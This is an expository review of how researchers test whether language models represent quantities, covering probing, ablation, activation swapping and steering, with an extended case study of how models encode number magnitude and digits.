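A network can also leave relations between its activations unused. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that the distance between two activations represents a relation only if some operation in the network uses that distance. Attention heads have such an operation because they compute dot products between vectors, but recurrent networks, an older design that compresses the text read so far into one vector, do not.

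### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment.

| Criterion | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Fit a probe for the property | The probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use | Edit the activation so that probes become less certain about the property | The model's output gets worse in the expected way |
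| Misrepresentation | Where the model makes an error, edit the activation so that probes move towards the true value | The output improves in the expected way |

Since we don't know how later layers decode an activation, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let g be a probe that outputs a probability for each possible label, and let a be the edit. The edit removes information about the property if

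H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every plausible probe g, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An edit that moves a probe's prediction from 99% "singular" to 50%, for example, raises the entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. A plausible probe is accurate and no larger than it needs to be, and researchers may also require it to be linear. The edit should leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged.

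The phrase "in the expected way" excludes changes caused by general damage to the model. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that the model uses number, because the verb would still agree with the subject.

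The third criterion concerns the model's errors. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The same test works for quantities. If a model outputs 1912 as the birth year of someone born in 1902, and a probe also outputs 1912, then editing the activation so that the probe outputs 1902 should correct the model's answer.

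Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, but suggests that researchers can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice. Some philosophers also hold that a model has beliefs only if it uses its internal representations.

### Williams on explaining success

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the kind of match that measurement theory describes, in which relations among activations mirror relations among things in the world. He argues that such a match gives activations their content only if it helps explain the model's success at a task. This requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the relations among its activations, and that its success depend on how closely those relations match the world.

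The second requirement is needed because matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's behaviour depends on those patterns, this match doesn't explain why the frog catches flies.

For language models, the more serious rival explanation is that the activations reflect the statistics of text. A model's activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between colours, but perhaps only because people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. Williams proposes testing the two explanations by adjusting the activations to match the world more closely, then adjusting them to match the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more.

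What counts as better performance depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people kept writing "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but an error for a model trained with human ratings to give true answers.

Williams discusses a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to his proposal. They changed the activations for city names so that a probe's reading of each city's coordinates moved towards or away from the true ones. Moving the reading away made two models significantly worse at naming each city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues did not test a rival structure based on word statistics, and that they scored the answers for truth although both models had learned only to predict text.

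His experiment would be harder to run for years than for capitals because it needs cases where the word statistics differ from the facts. Australia may be such a case for capitals, if people mention it more often with Sydney than with Canberra. But Karkada and colleagues' results suggest that for years, the word statistics have a structure similar to that of the years themselves.

### Is decodability enough?

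Harding accepts that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state a representation, but she points out that they also use representations to explain behaviour, as in the example of BERT and "waltzes". That explanation implies that BERT would have done better if it had represented the word correctly, and a probe's accuracy cannot support that claim. Even if a probe that works on new inputs has found real structure in the activations, that is not enough to show that the model represents a quantity in the sense such explanations require.

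Williams would answer that decoding a quantity from a model's activations doesn't establish what those activations represent. If they match both the calendar and the statistics of text, a probe trained on calendar years will succeed whichever one the model relies on. He would also say that if a match were enough for representation, almost any structure would represent almost anything.

Both replies apply only if we want to explain what the model does. Someone who only wants to predict a label from activations can stop after showing that the label is decodable, but should then call it "decodable" rather than say that the model "represents" it.

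### Removing, swapping and steering

Researchers can edit an activation h along a direction v in three ways. Let v have length 1, so that v·h is the activation's reading along v. In the table's example, h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the reading is 3. The average reading over all inputs is 2, and another input has a reading of 7.

| Edit | Formula | Edited activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
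| Remove the direction | h − (v·h − average)v | (4.4, −0.8) | 2 |
| Swap in another input's reading | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | (7.4, 3.2) | 7 |
| Steer with strength α = 1 | h + αv | (5.6, 0.8) | 4 |

To test whether the model uses the quantity, the researcher removes the probe's direction by giving every input the same value along it, then checks whether the model gets worse at tasks that need the quantity. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may predict the quantity from another. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until new probes can't predict the quantity.

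To swap a reading, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as questions about people born in 1902 and 1957, and copies the reading along the probe's direction from the second run into the first. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move from 1902 towards 1957. The researcher can then replace the whole activation instead and compare the two changes to see how much of the full effect this one direction accounts for.

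To steer, the researcher adds multiples of v, positive and negative, and records the answer at each strength.

Each edit needs a comparison with random directions, because any large enough disturbance can change the output. For this comparison, the researcher should add a random vector as long as the real edit. A swap along a random direction would be too weak a control. In Llama-2-13B, where activations have 5,120 coordinates, it typically moves the activation only 1/72 as far as replacing it completely. A direction fitted to an unrelated quantity is a stricter control, because the model is more likely to respond to it than to a random one.

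*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) compared edits along fitted directions with edits along random vectors in a task where models compare two entities. The fitted directions predicted every property with an R² above 0.8, but for latitude, edits along them had less of an advantage over random vectors. The paper suggests that the latitude direction may not matter much.

A probe's weights may be a poor direction for steering. Suppose the activation for value x is (x, x + n), where n is noise. The best probe uses only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0). But when x rises by 1, the average activation moves by (1, 1). If later layers rely mostly on the second coordinate, steering along (1, 0) will have little effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that steering along probe weights had a weaker effect than steering along the difference between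 two classes' average activations. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.25 to 0.46.

### What a dose-response curve adds

Steering at a single strength can show that a direction affects the output. A dose-response curve, which plots the model's answer against steering strength, can also provide evidence about the order and spacing of values along the direction. If the quantity in the answer keeps rising as the strength increases, the values are in the right order.

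Steering can also test whether the model spaces values evenly along a direction. Suppose the model places value x at position p(x), and later layers turn each position into an answer through a function r. If the model answers correctly without any edit, then r(p(x)) = x. Steering with strength α produces the answer r(p(x) + α). If equal steps in α always change the answer by equal amounts, r is a straight line over that range, so p must be one too. If the model placed values by their base-2 logarithms, increasing α in steps of 1 from x = 10 would give answers of 20, 40 and 80.

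This argument assumes that the answer depends on the quantity only through this direction. If the model also uses other directions, the curve shows how the model converts our edits into answers, but not how it spaces the values on ordinary inputs. The curve also applies only to edit strengths within the tested range.

Averaging over inputs can make the spacing look more even than it is. Suppose a model states birth years for 100 people, and each answer jumps once by 50 years, with the jumps spread evenly across steering strengths. The average rises in an almost straight line, although no individual answer changes gradually. Averages can also hide reversals, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the slope of the average curve and the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way.

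A slope alone gives little information about the shape of a model's response to steering. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), straight lines fitted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses with an R² of at least 0.90. This fit justifies reporting a slope, but logarithmic spacing can also produce an R² that high. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) adds that slopes depend on the steering strengths tested and no longer describe the response once it reaches its ceiling.

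Strong steering can even reverse the effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered models towards various personas and found that the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the answers' coherence fell towards zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rise and fall mathematically for the probabilities of the target words. A decline at extreme strengths is therefore weak evidence against order. But researchers should fix the range of strengths in advance, for instance by matching it to the range of readings on ordinary inputs, so that they can't discard the part of the curve that falls.

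### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui applied these ideas in several models to six numeric properties from the database Wikidata: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places. They recorded its answers and its activations at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

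The directions came from partial least squares regression, which, unlike principal component analysis, takes the answers into account. Its first component is the direction along which activations vary most strongly together with the answers, and each later component captures more of what remains. In Llama-2-13B, seven components predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. R² was 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other properties. Regressions on shuffled answers or random vectors were not predictive.

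They then steered along one component at a time, using 80 strengths that covered the range of readings in the training data. They tested 100 new people or places per property. They added the vector at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, because later layers can undo an edit.

In Llama-2-13B, the rank correlation between the steering strength and the quantity the model stated averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is difficult because it wraps around at 180 degrees. Elevation was the hardest of the six quantities to decode but among the easiest to steer, so a probe's score can be a poor guide to how well steering will work.

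The results depend on the component chosen. For Karl Popper, the rank correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.98 across six components, and the steadily rising years quoted earlier come from the best one. Along the first component, the answer fell from 1902 to 1619 and then rose to 1888 as the strength became more negative. A researcher who picks the best component after seeing the curves should test it again on new people.

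Heinzerling and Inui claim only that the representation is monotonic, which amounts to an ordinal scale, and their results for population don't support a stronger claim. With no edit, the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau was 40,000. The first step up in edit strength changed this to 10 million, and later steps gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The rank correlation was 0.98, because the answers never fell as the edit strength rose. But the answer changed by very unequal amounts, even on a logarithmic scale. The first step multiplied it by 250, while the last five left it unchanged.

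These jumps are evidence against even spacing in the model's answers, but weaker evidence about its activations. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps may come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often certain numbers appear in text. A model that always gives its most probable answer can also jump from one number to another while the probabilities change smoothly. Averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would show whether this average changes more evenly than the most probable answer does.

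The directions may also not be specific to one property. When Heinzerling and Inui steered along one property's direction and asked the model about another property, the rank correlation averaged 0.53 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.65 for the intended property. In Llama-2-13B the figures were 0.58 and 0.85. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later should usually die later. But the small difference between the two correlations in the 7B model suggests that its directions partly encode "a larger number" in general, so these edits may fail Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged.

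### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can produce an activation that no ordinary input would. Suppose activations fill a disc of radius 1, and we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc, although both original points were on its edge. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to explain the problem, which they also found in practice with three common methods of editing activations.

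This problem especially affects quantities that models represent along a curve, such as years or character counts, because moving the activation in a straight line takes it off the curve. Replacing part of the activation with its average for another value, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, keeps the activation closer to the curve.

Grant and colleagues argue that an edit can push activations outside their normal range without harm if later layers ignore the difference. The edit is harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as predicted for the wrong reason.

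### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how swapping a single direction can make a model seem to use a quantity it ignores. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes the quantity but later layers ignore it, while the second is always 0 on ordinary inputs but would change the output if it were nonzero. Input A gives (2, 0) and input B gives (0, 0). If we replace B's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with A's, B's activation becomes (1, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, but the diagonal seems to carry a quantity that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues found real cases in feed-forward layers, and argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

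Replacing B's whole activation exposes the error, because the activation becomes (2, 0) and the output stays the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the example, swapping along the other diagonal gives (1, −1), which moves the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. So when one direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the remaining directions must push the output the other way. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence that the direction carries the quantity.

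Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are particularly prone to exaggerating that effect. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts a direction until swapping it produces the desired output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that these swaps often had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, and that most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect the network itself produces. Training an ordinary probe doesn't favor directions with large effects, because it ignores the effects of edits.

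In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on all the test prompts, in four language models. When these pushed individual neurons outside their normal activity, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on a gendered-pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways. Distance from ordinary activations did not reveal the problem, since the misleading edits tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones.

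A better check was to rerun the edited model while keeping later neurons within the range they show on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity. This check separated genuine from misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when only their combination was abnormal.

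In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for simple swaps and steering, but this check would miss nearly all abnormal combinations of neuron activations.

### When an edit has no effect

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the quantity, because later layers may recover it from the rest of the activation. For example, if the activation is (x, x²) for positive x, a later layer can recover x after we erase the first coordinate by taking the square root of the second. Harding notes that nonlinear probes can still recover a property after iterative null space projection has made every linear probe fail. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a quantity, researchers should check that a nonlinear probe also fails on the edited activations.

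An edit can also leave the answer unchanged because other parts of the model compensate for it, or because the information has already moved to another token position. If replacing the whole activation doesn't change the answer either, the null result for one direction shows only that this layer and position don't matter for the answer, and the researcher should repeat the test elsewhere, as others have done layer by layer for the size of numbers. If replacing the whole activation changes the answer but editing the direction does not, the model probably uses something else in the activation, possibly the same quantity in a form the probe missed.

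## Numbers in language models as a worked case

Language models seem to encode the size of a number in several forms at once, which makes numbers a good case for these tests. Researchers know the true value of every input, yet their conclusions look incompatible: that models encode values linearly, that they place large values closer together than small ones, and that they store each digit separately on a circle. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and may not hold for the largest current models.

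### What "linearly" means

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted a ridge probe at each layer to predict the numbers in the question, and R² was high at every layer.

The probe's target is log₂ x, not x, in both the preprint and the conference version, so "linearly" means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives the logarithm of the number. Equal steps along the probe's direction correspond to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 1 million to 2 million. Zhu and colleagues took logarithms to keep the fit numerically stable and did not compare the logarithm with any other target.

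*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) nevertheless treat this result as a claim that models space raw values evenly. Both found compressed spacing and suggest that it can look linear because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges. The earlier result doesn't need that explanation, because the probe's target was already logarithmic.

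A high R² is also easy to get on these numbers. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly over their range, a probe that detects only the number of digits gets an R² of 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave nearly the same reading for all numbers of the same length. Deeper layers hold information beyond length, since probes predicted the real numbers better than random numbers of the same length. But at every layer, fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true value. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear one.

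### Spacing without labels

AlQuabeh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which does not use the numbers' true values and so cannot impose their spacing. They prompted six models with patterns such as "12=12, 985=985, 104=104, 1003=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers ranged from 1 to 20 or fell in bands around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020.

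They projected the activations onto the first principal component and measured the gaps between the averages of successive bands. Their index, β, is the ratio of each gap to the one before it. Because values rise tenfold from one band to the next, β would be 10 if the spacing were linear and 1 if it were logarithmic. A β below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithmic scale.

They then repeated the analysis with partial least squares, the method Heinzerling and Inui used, which does use the true values. As a control, they replaced the numbers with random letter strings of the same lengths and counted longer strings as larger. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation on the first principal component.

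| Model | Order, numbers | Order, letters | β without labels | β with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

β never comes near 10 without labels. It is higher with labels in all six models, as we would expect if the labels bias the readout towards their own even spacing. The comparison is imperfect, because the two methods usually selected different layers, and the figure for Mistral-7B has a standard deviation of 8.28.

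Letter strings have no magnitude, but in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B the first component orders them almost as well as it orders numbers. Length alone could therefore explain the order in those two models. It could also explain the spacing, because each band has about one more digit than the band before, and a model that encoded only the number of digits, in even steps, would have a β of 1. GPT-2 Large gives the best evidence for something beyond length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are too poorly ordered for β to mean much.

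### Three models of distance

Cacioli compared distances between activations instead of positions along one component. The main experiment used 26 values: the whole numbers from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", and the average activation over the five served as that value's centroid. The 26 centroids form 325 pairs. For each layer, Cacioli fitted three rival formulas to the distance d between the centroids for m and n:

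- linear: d = a + b|m − n|
- logarithmic: d = a + b|log m − log n|
- power law: d = a + b|mᵖ − nᵖ|, with the exponent p also fitted

The analysis plan, registered in advance, focused on the second half of the layers in the two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 of these layers in each model, whether Cacioli measured distance in a straight line or by angle. At Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, and the linear one 0.14 to 0.32. The fitted exponent p was about 0.01, and a power law with an exponent that small is almost exactly logarithmic. The logarithmic formula also fit better at all 14 layers tested in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, although R² was mostly no higher than 0.54.

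The logarithm also did better than the linear formula for durations from 1 second to 1 year and lengths from 1 metre to 1,000 km. For durations, however, the power law did better than the logarithm at 9 of 16 layers in Llama and 4 of 16 in Mistral.

Digit count is less of a problem here than in the bands around powers of ten. It accounted for 8–15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the number. Frequency is another possible confound, because the frequency of an integer n in 500,000 web documents fell roughly as n^(−0.77), which makes log frequency roughly linear in log n. Cacioli therefore tested 26 nouns that were about as probable as the numbers. The distances between these nouns followed their meanings but hardly their frequencies.

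The result shows strong compression but doesn't establish that it is logarithmic. Cacioli acknowledges that rank correlations between distances cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. The logarithms of the 26 numbers also have a correlation of 0.99 with their ranks, so a formula based on rank should fit nearly as well. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) avoids this problem by using every integer from 1 to 100, where rank and raw value are the same. In the language models in its stronger vision-language systems, the first principal component followed log n with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for n. The weaker systems were less consistent, and one fitted n better.

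### Spacing in units of scatter

A follow-up paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), measured how much the activations for each number vary across the five sentences. When animals estimate quantities, their errors grow in proportion to the quantity. Cacioli tested whether the scatter of the activations also grows as n¹. It shrank instead, falling along the main direction of the centroids as n^(−0.19) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and n^(−0.21) in Mistral, so the scatter for 1,000 was about a quarter of the scatter for 1.

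This result is closer to the animal data than the comparison with n¹ suggests. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so constant scatter produces errors that grow in proportion to the number. These activations should therefore be compared with n⁰, and the measured exponents are much closer to 0 than to 1.

The result also makes the spacing between numbers depend on the unit of distance. If scatter along a logarithmic axis is proportional to n^(−0.19), measuring steps in units of scatter turns the axis into a power law with an exponent of 0.19. Both scales are compressed, but the step from 100 to 1,000 is 2.4 times as long as the step from 1 to 10 on the power-law scale, whereas the two are equal on the logarithmic scale. Five sentences give only a rough estimate of scatter, and the correlation of about 0.84 between scatter and a number's frequency suggests that scatter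 partly reflects how varied the number's usual contexts are.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B's addition errors were often not the near misses we would expect if it worked only with approximate magnitudes. When it added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, often not the last one. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. It was also no better at comparing numbers that differed by hundreds than numbers that differed by units. Its accuracy was 94% when two numbers differed only in the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

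Levy and Geva then trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. For a digit t, the target was the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

which places the ten digits around a circle, with 9 next to 0. Two weighted sums predict the two coordinates, and the angle gives the digit. On average over all but the earliest layers, these probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. The same method in other bases was usually right for no more than 20%. Placing all 2,000 numbers around one large circle gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

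High accuracy in base 10 shows that the digits are decodable, but not that they lie on a circle. Every digit from 0 to 9 appears in the probe's training data, so the circle could come from the labels, as the order of the bracket depths could. A stricter test would be to leave every number with a 7 in the tens place out of the training data and check whether the probe puts 7 between 6 and 8.

Other evidence does point to repeating codes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that different families of models develop equivalent wave-like patterns in their number embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such periodic structure is universal, but that its linear separability depends on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser.

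A code like this can mislead a linear probe for size. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 lie on a perfect circle and the activation contains nothing else. The best linear probe then gives these readings:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

If a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, a linear probe can predict a digit's value from its position with an R² of 0.63. Three such circles, one for each digit place, give the same R² for the numbers from 0 to 999. Yet the single-digit probe gives 0 a higher value than 3, and 9 a lower value than 6. A probe can therefore reach a moderate R² for number size even when the model has no direction for "larger".

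### Numbers as strings of characters

Digit codes also affect which numbers a model treats as similar. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The first is edit distance, the number of characters we must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are at distance 1. The second depends on the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and for positive numbers it is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger.

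The logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, the edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the variance explained by both together to 57%. The ratings are the models' answers, not a probe's output, so they independently support compressed spacing. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

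The two kinds of similarity were also mixed together inside Llama-3.1-8b. The readings of a probe for logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. A probe for edit distance was less selective, and its readings correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and at 0.53 with logarithmic distance.

This mixture can cause practical errors. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to pick the test tube whose concentration was closest to a required one, such as 785 parts per million, when the choices were 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the tube that shared more digits with the required concentration in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. GPT-4o made this error in only 0.02% and 0.41% of cases, respectively.

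### Which form the model uses

Edits to activations suggest that arithmetic relies heavily on digits. Using prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva reflected an activation in Llama 3 8B through the centre of a digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit and drop any carry, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended answer for only 10–15% of numbers, but came close for about half. A linear edit aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

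Zhu and colleagues found a similar dependence on digits in Mistral-7B, which has a separate token for each one. In the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at one digit with the activation from a run in which the first number was 9999. When they did this at the second digit, the copied activation carried decodable information about both digits so far, 99. If the model had used that value, the first number would have become 9978 and the answer 11212. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the 6 had become a 9.

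Steering also gives some evidence that magnitude matters. Zhu and colleagues took the direction of a probe for the answer's logarithm and added it to the model's activations at six middle layers. The model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases, well above the rate for a control edit. They counted any increase as a success, so the experiment tests whether the direction points towards larger numbers, not whether equal steps along it multiply the answer by equal factors.

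Cacioli steered models while they compared quantities, and first had to find a direction to steer along. A ridge probe for the logarithm of the number had an R² of 1 at every layer. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates and there were only 26 values to fit, so the probe would have scored perfectly whatever the spacing, and its score could not be used to tell which layer encoded magnitude best. Cacioli instead checked the direction against the first principal component of the centroids, and compared its effect with those of ten random directions.

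| Model | Early layer | Effect relative to random | Layer with strongest geometry | Effect relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 4.1 | 23 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13 | 2.9 | 22 | 2.3 |

At layer 5 of Llama, the edit along the probe's direction moved the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction. At layer 23, where distances matched the logarithmic formula best, the probe's direction had little more effect than a random one. The paper gives two different figures for the size of the layer 23 effect, so only its ratio to the random effect is safe to quote. The contrast between the layers is much smaller in Mistral. The contrast also comes from an exploratory analysis, because both models answered nearly every prompt in the planned experiment correctly, which left little room for steering to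 help.

Cacioli concludes that a layer with a well-organised encoding of magnitude need not be the one that affects the model's output, but notes that late layers may use magnitude nonlinearly or along other directions. Timing could also explain the result. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, replacing activations at the number tokens affected the answer mainly before layer 14, while after layer 20 only the last token mattered. Late layers may therefore no longer use the information at a number's own token, even if the number is still neatly encoded there.

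### Accurate probes and wrong answers

Models can also give wrong answers about quantities that a probe reads correctly. Cacioli asked Llama and Mistral which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose with the ratio between the two numbers, from 75% at 1.05 to 89% at 3. Weber's law describes the same pattern in people, who need a fixed percentage difference to tell two quantities apart. Llama's estimated threshold was a 20% difference, within the human range of 10–25%, but the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

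For durations and lengths, both models answered at chance, even though the distances between their activations were logarithmic. But the questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", and activations for equal amounts in different units were further apart than those for different amounts in the same unit. The models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. The registered plan called for a single-unit version in this situation, but Cacioli did not run it.

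Mistral also scored 50% on pairs of ordinary digits, apparently by always choosing the same position. Cacioli attributes this to the model's failure to use magnitude when answering. However, both models scored at least 97.6% on digit comparisons in the planned steering experiment, so the wording of the prompt seems a more likely cause.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner found a wider gap in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes picked the larger number 93.5–98.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. The models were always right when both numbers used the same notation.

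These probes could be accurate even if the models never compared the numbers. If the last token's activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, the linear probe itself can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues infer that some models do compare the numbers, because in four of the seven the comparison probe beat methods based on decoded magnitudes when the numbers were close. This is suggestive, but the comparison probe may have done better on close cases because finding the larger number is easier than predicting the exact ratio.

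Some of the failures came from the prompt. When the prompt had a single worked example, Llama-2-7B copied the position of that example's correct answer, and chose the other position when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. Adding more examples improved every model. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded a probe's accuracy on the comparison. The larger GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time without fine-tuning.

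The same study gives only limited evidence for a shared scale of magnitude. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation fitted almost perfectly, but one trained only on decimals had an R² of just 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. So a direction that works for both notations exists, but training a probe on one notation does not recover it.

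Similar gaps appear when models count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), probes on seven models recovered the true number of items with 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy, while the models' own accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.89. Even when a model answered wrongly, the probes recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases, so they were not simply reading the answer the model was about to give. The probes failed on counts outside the range used in training.

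*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that editing a decodable count at the final token did not change the answer. Editing other directions did change it, but those directions became active at nearly the same depth when the model only copied a number, which suggests that they carry any numerical output, not just counts. Making a number easier to decode does not guarantee correct arithmetic either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), extra training made the last digit of a sum highly decodable, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

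### A verdict on number magnitude

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | Probes beat controls with the same digit count, and recover most numbers digit by digit |
| Ordered | Yes, coarsely | Most models order numbers of different lengths, but readings are too noisy for close numbers and transfer poorly between notations |
| Evenly spaced | No for raw values; roughly even for logarithms | Distances and similarity ratings both show compression, but its exact form depends on the unit of distance |
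| Used | Digits yes; magnitude in part | Editing a digit can change the answer as expected, while steering magnitude has less specific or smaller effects |

The main measurements can all be right, because a single activation can contain both a direction for magnitude and a circle for each digit. Suppose an activation has seven coordinates: log₁₀ x, and two for each of three digit circles of radius 1. A linear probe recovers the logarithm perfectly, and circular probes recover every digit. The distance from 200 to 100 is 0.69, but the distance from 200 to 199 is 1.07, because all three digits change. If we stretch the magnitude coordinate fivefold, the distances become 1.63 and 1.07, so 199 is now closer to 200 than 100 is. Both kinds of probe still work perfectly, so their accuracy does not show whether magnitude or digits dominate the distances.

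The measurements conflict less than the broader interpretations of them. Levy and Geva contrast digits with value in their summary, but their results don't exclude a separate code for approximate value, and they acknowledge that several representations may coexist. A probe that is usually within 10% of the true number would almost never return the exact integer, but it could still order most pairs. Approximate value cannot replace digits in exact addition, because numbers such as 873 and 874 differ by only about 0.1%.

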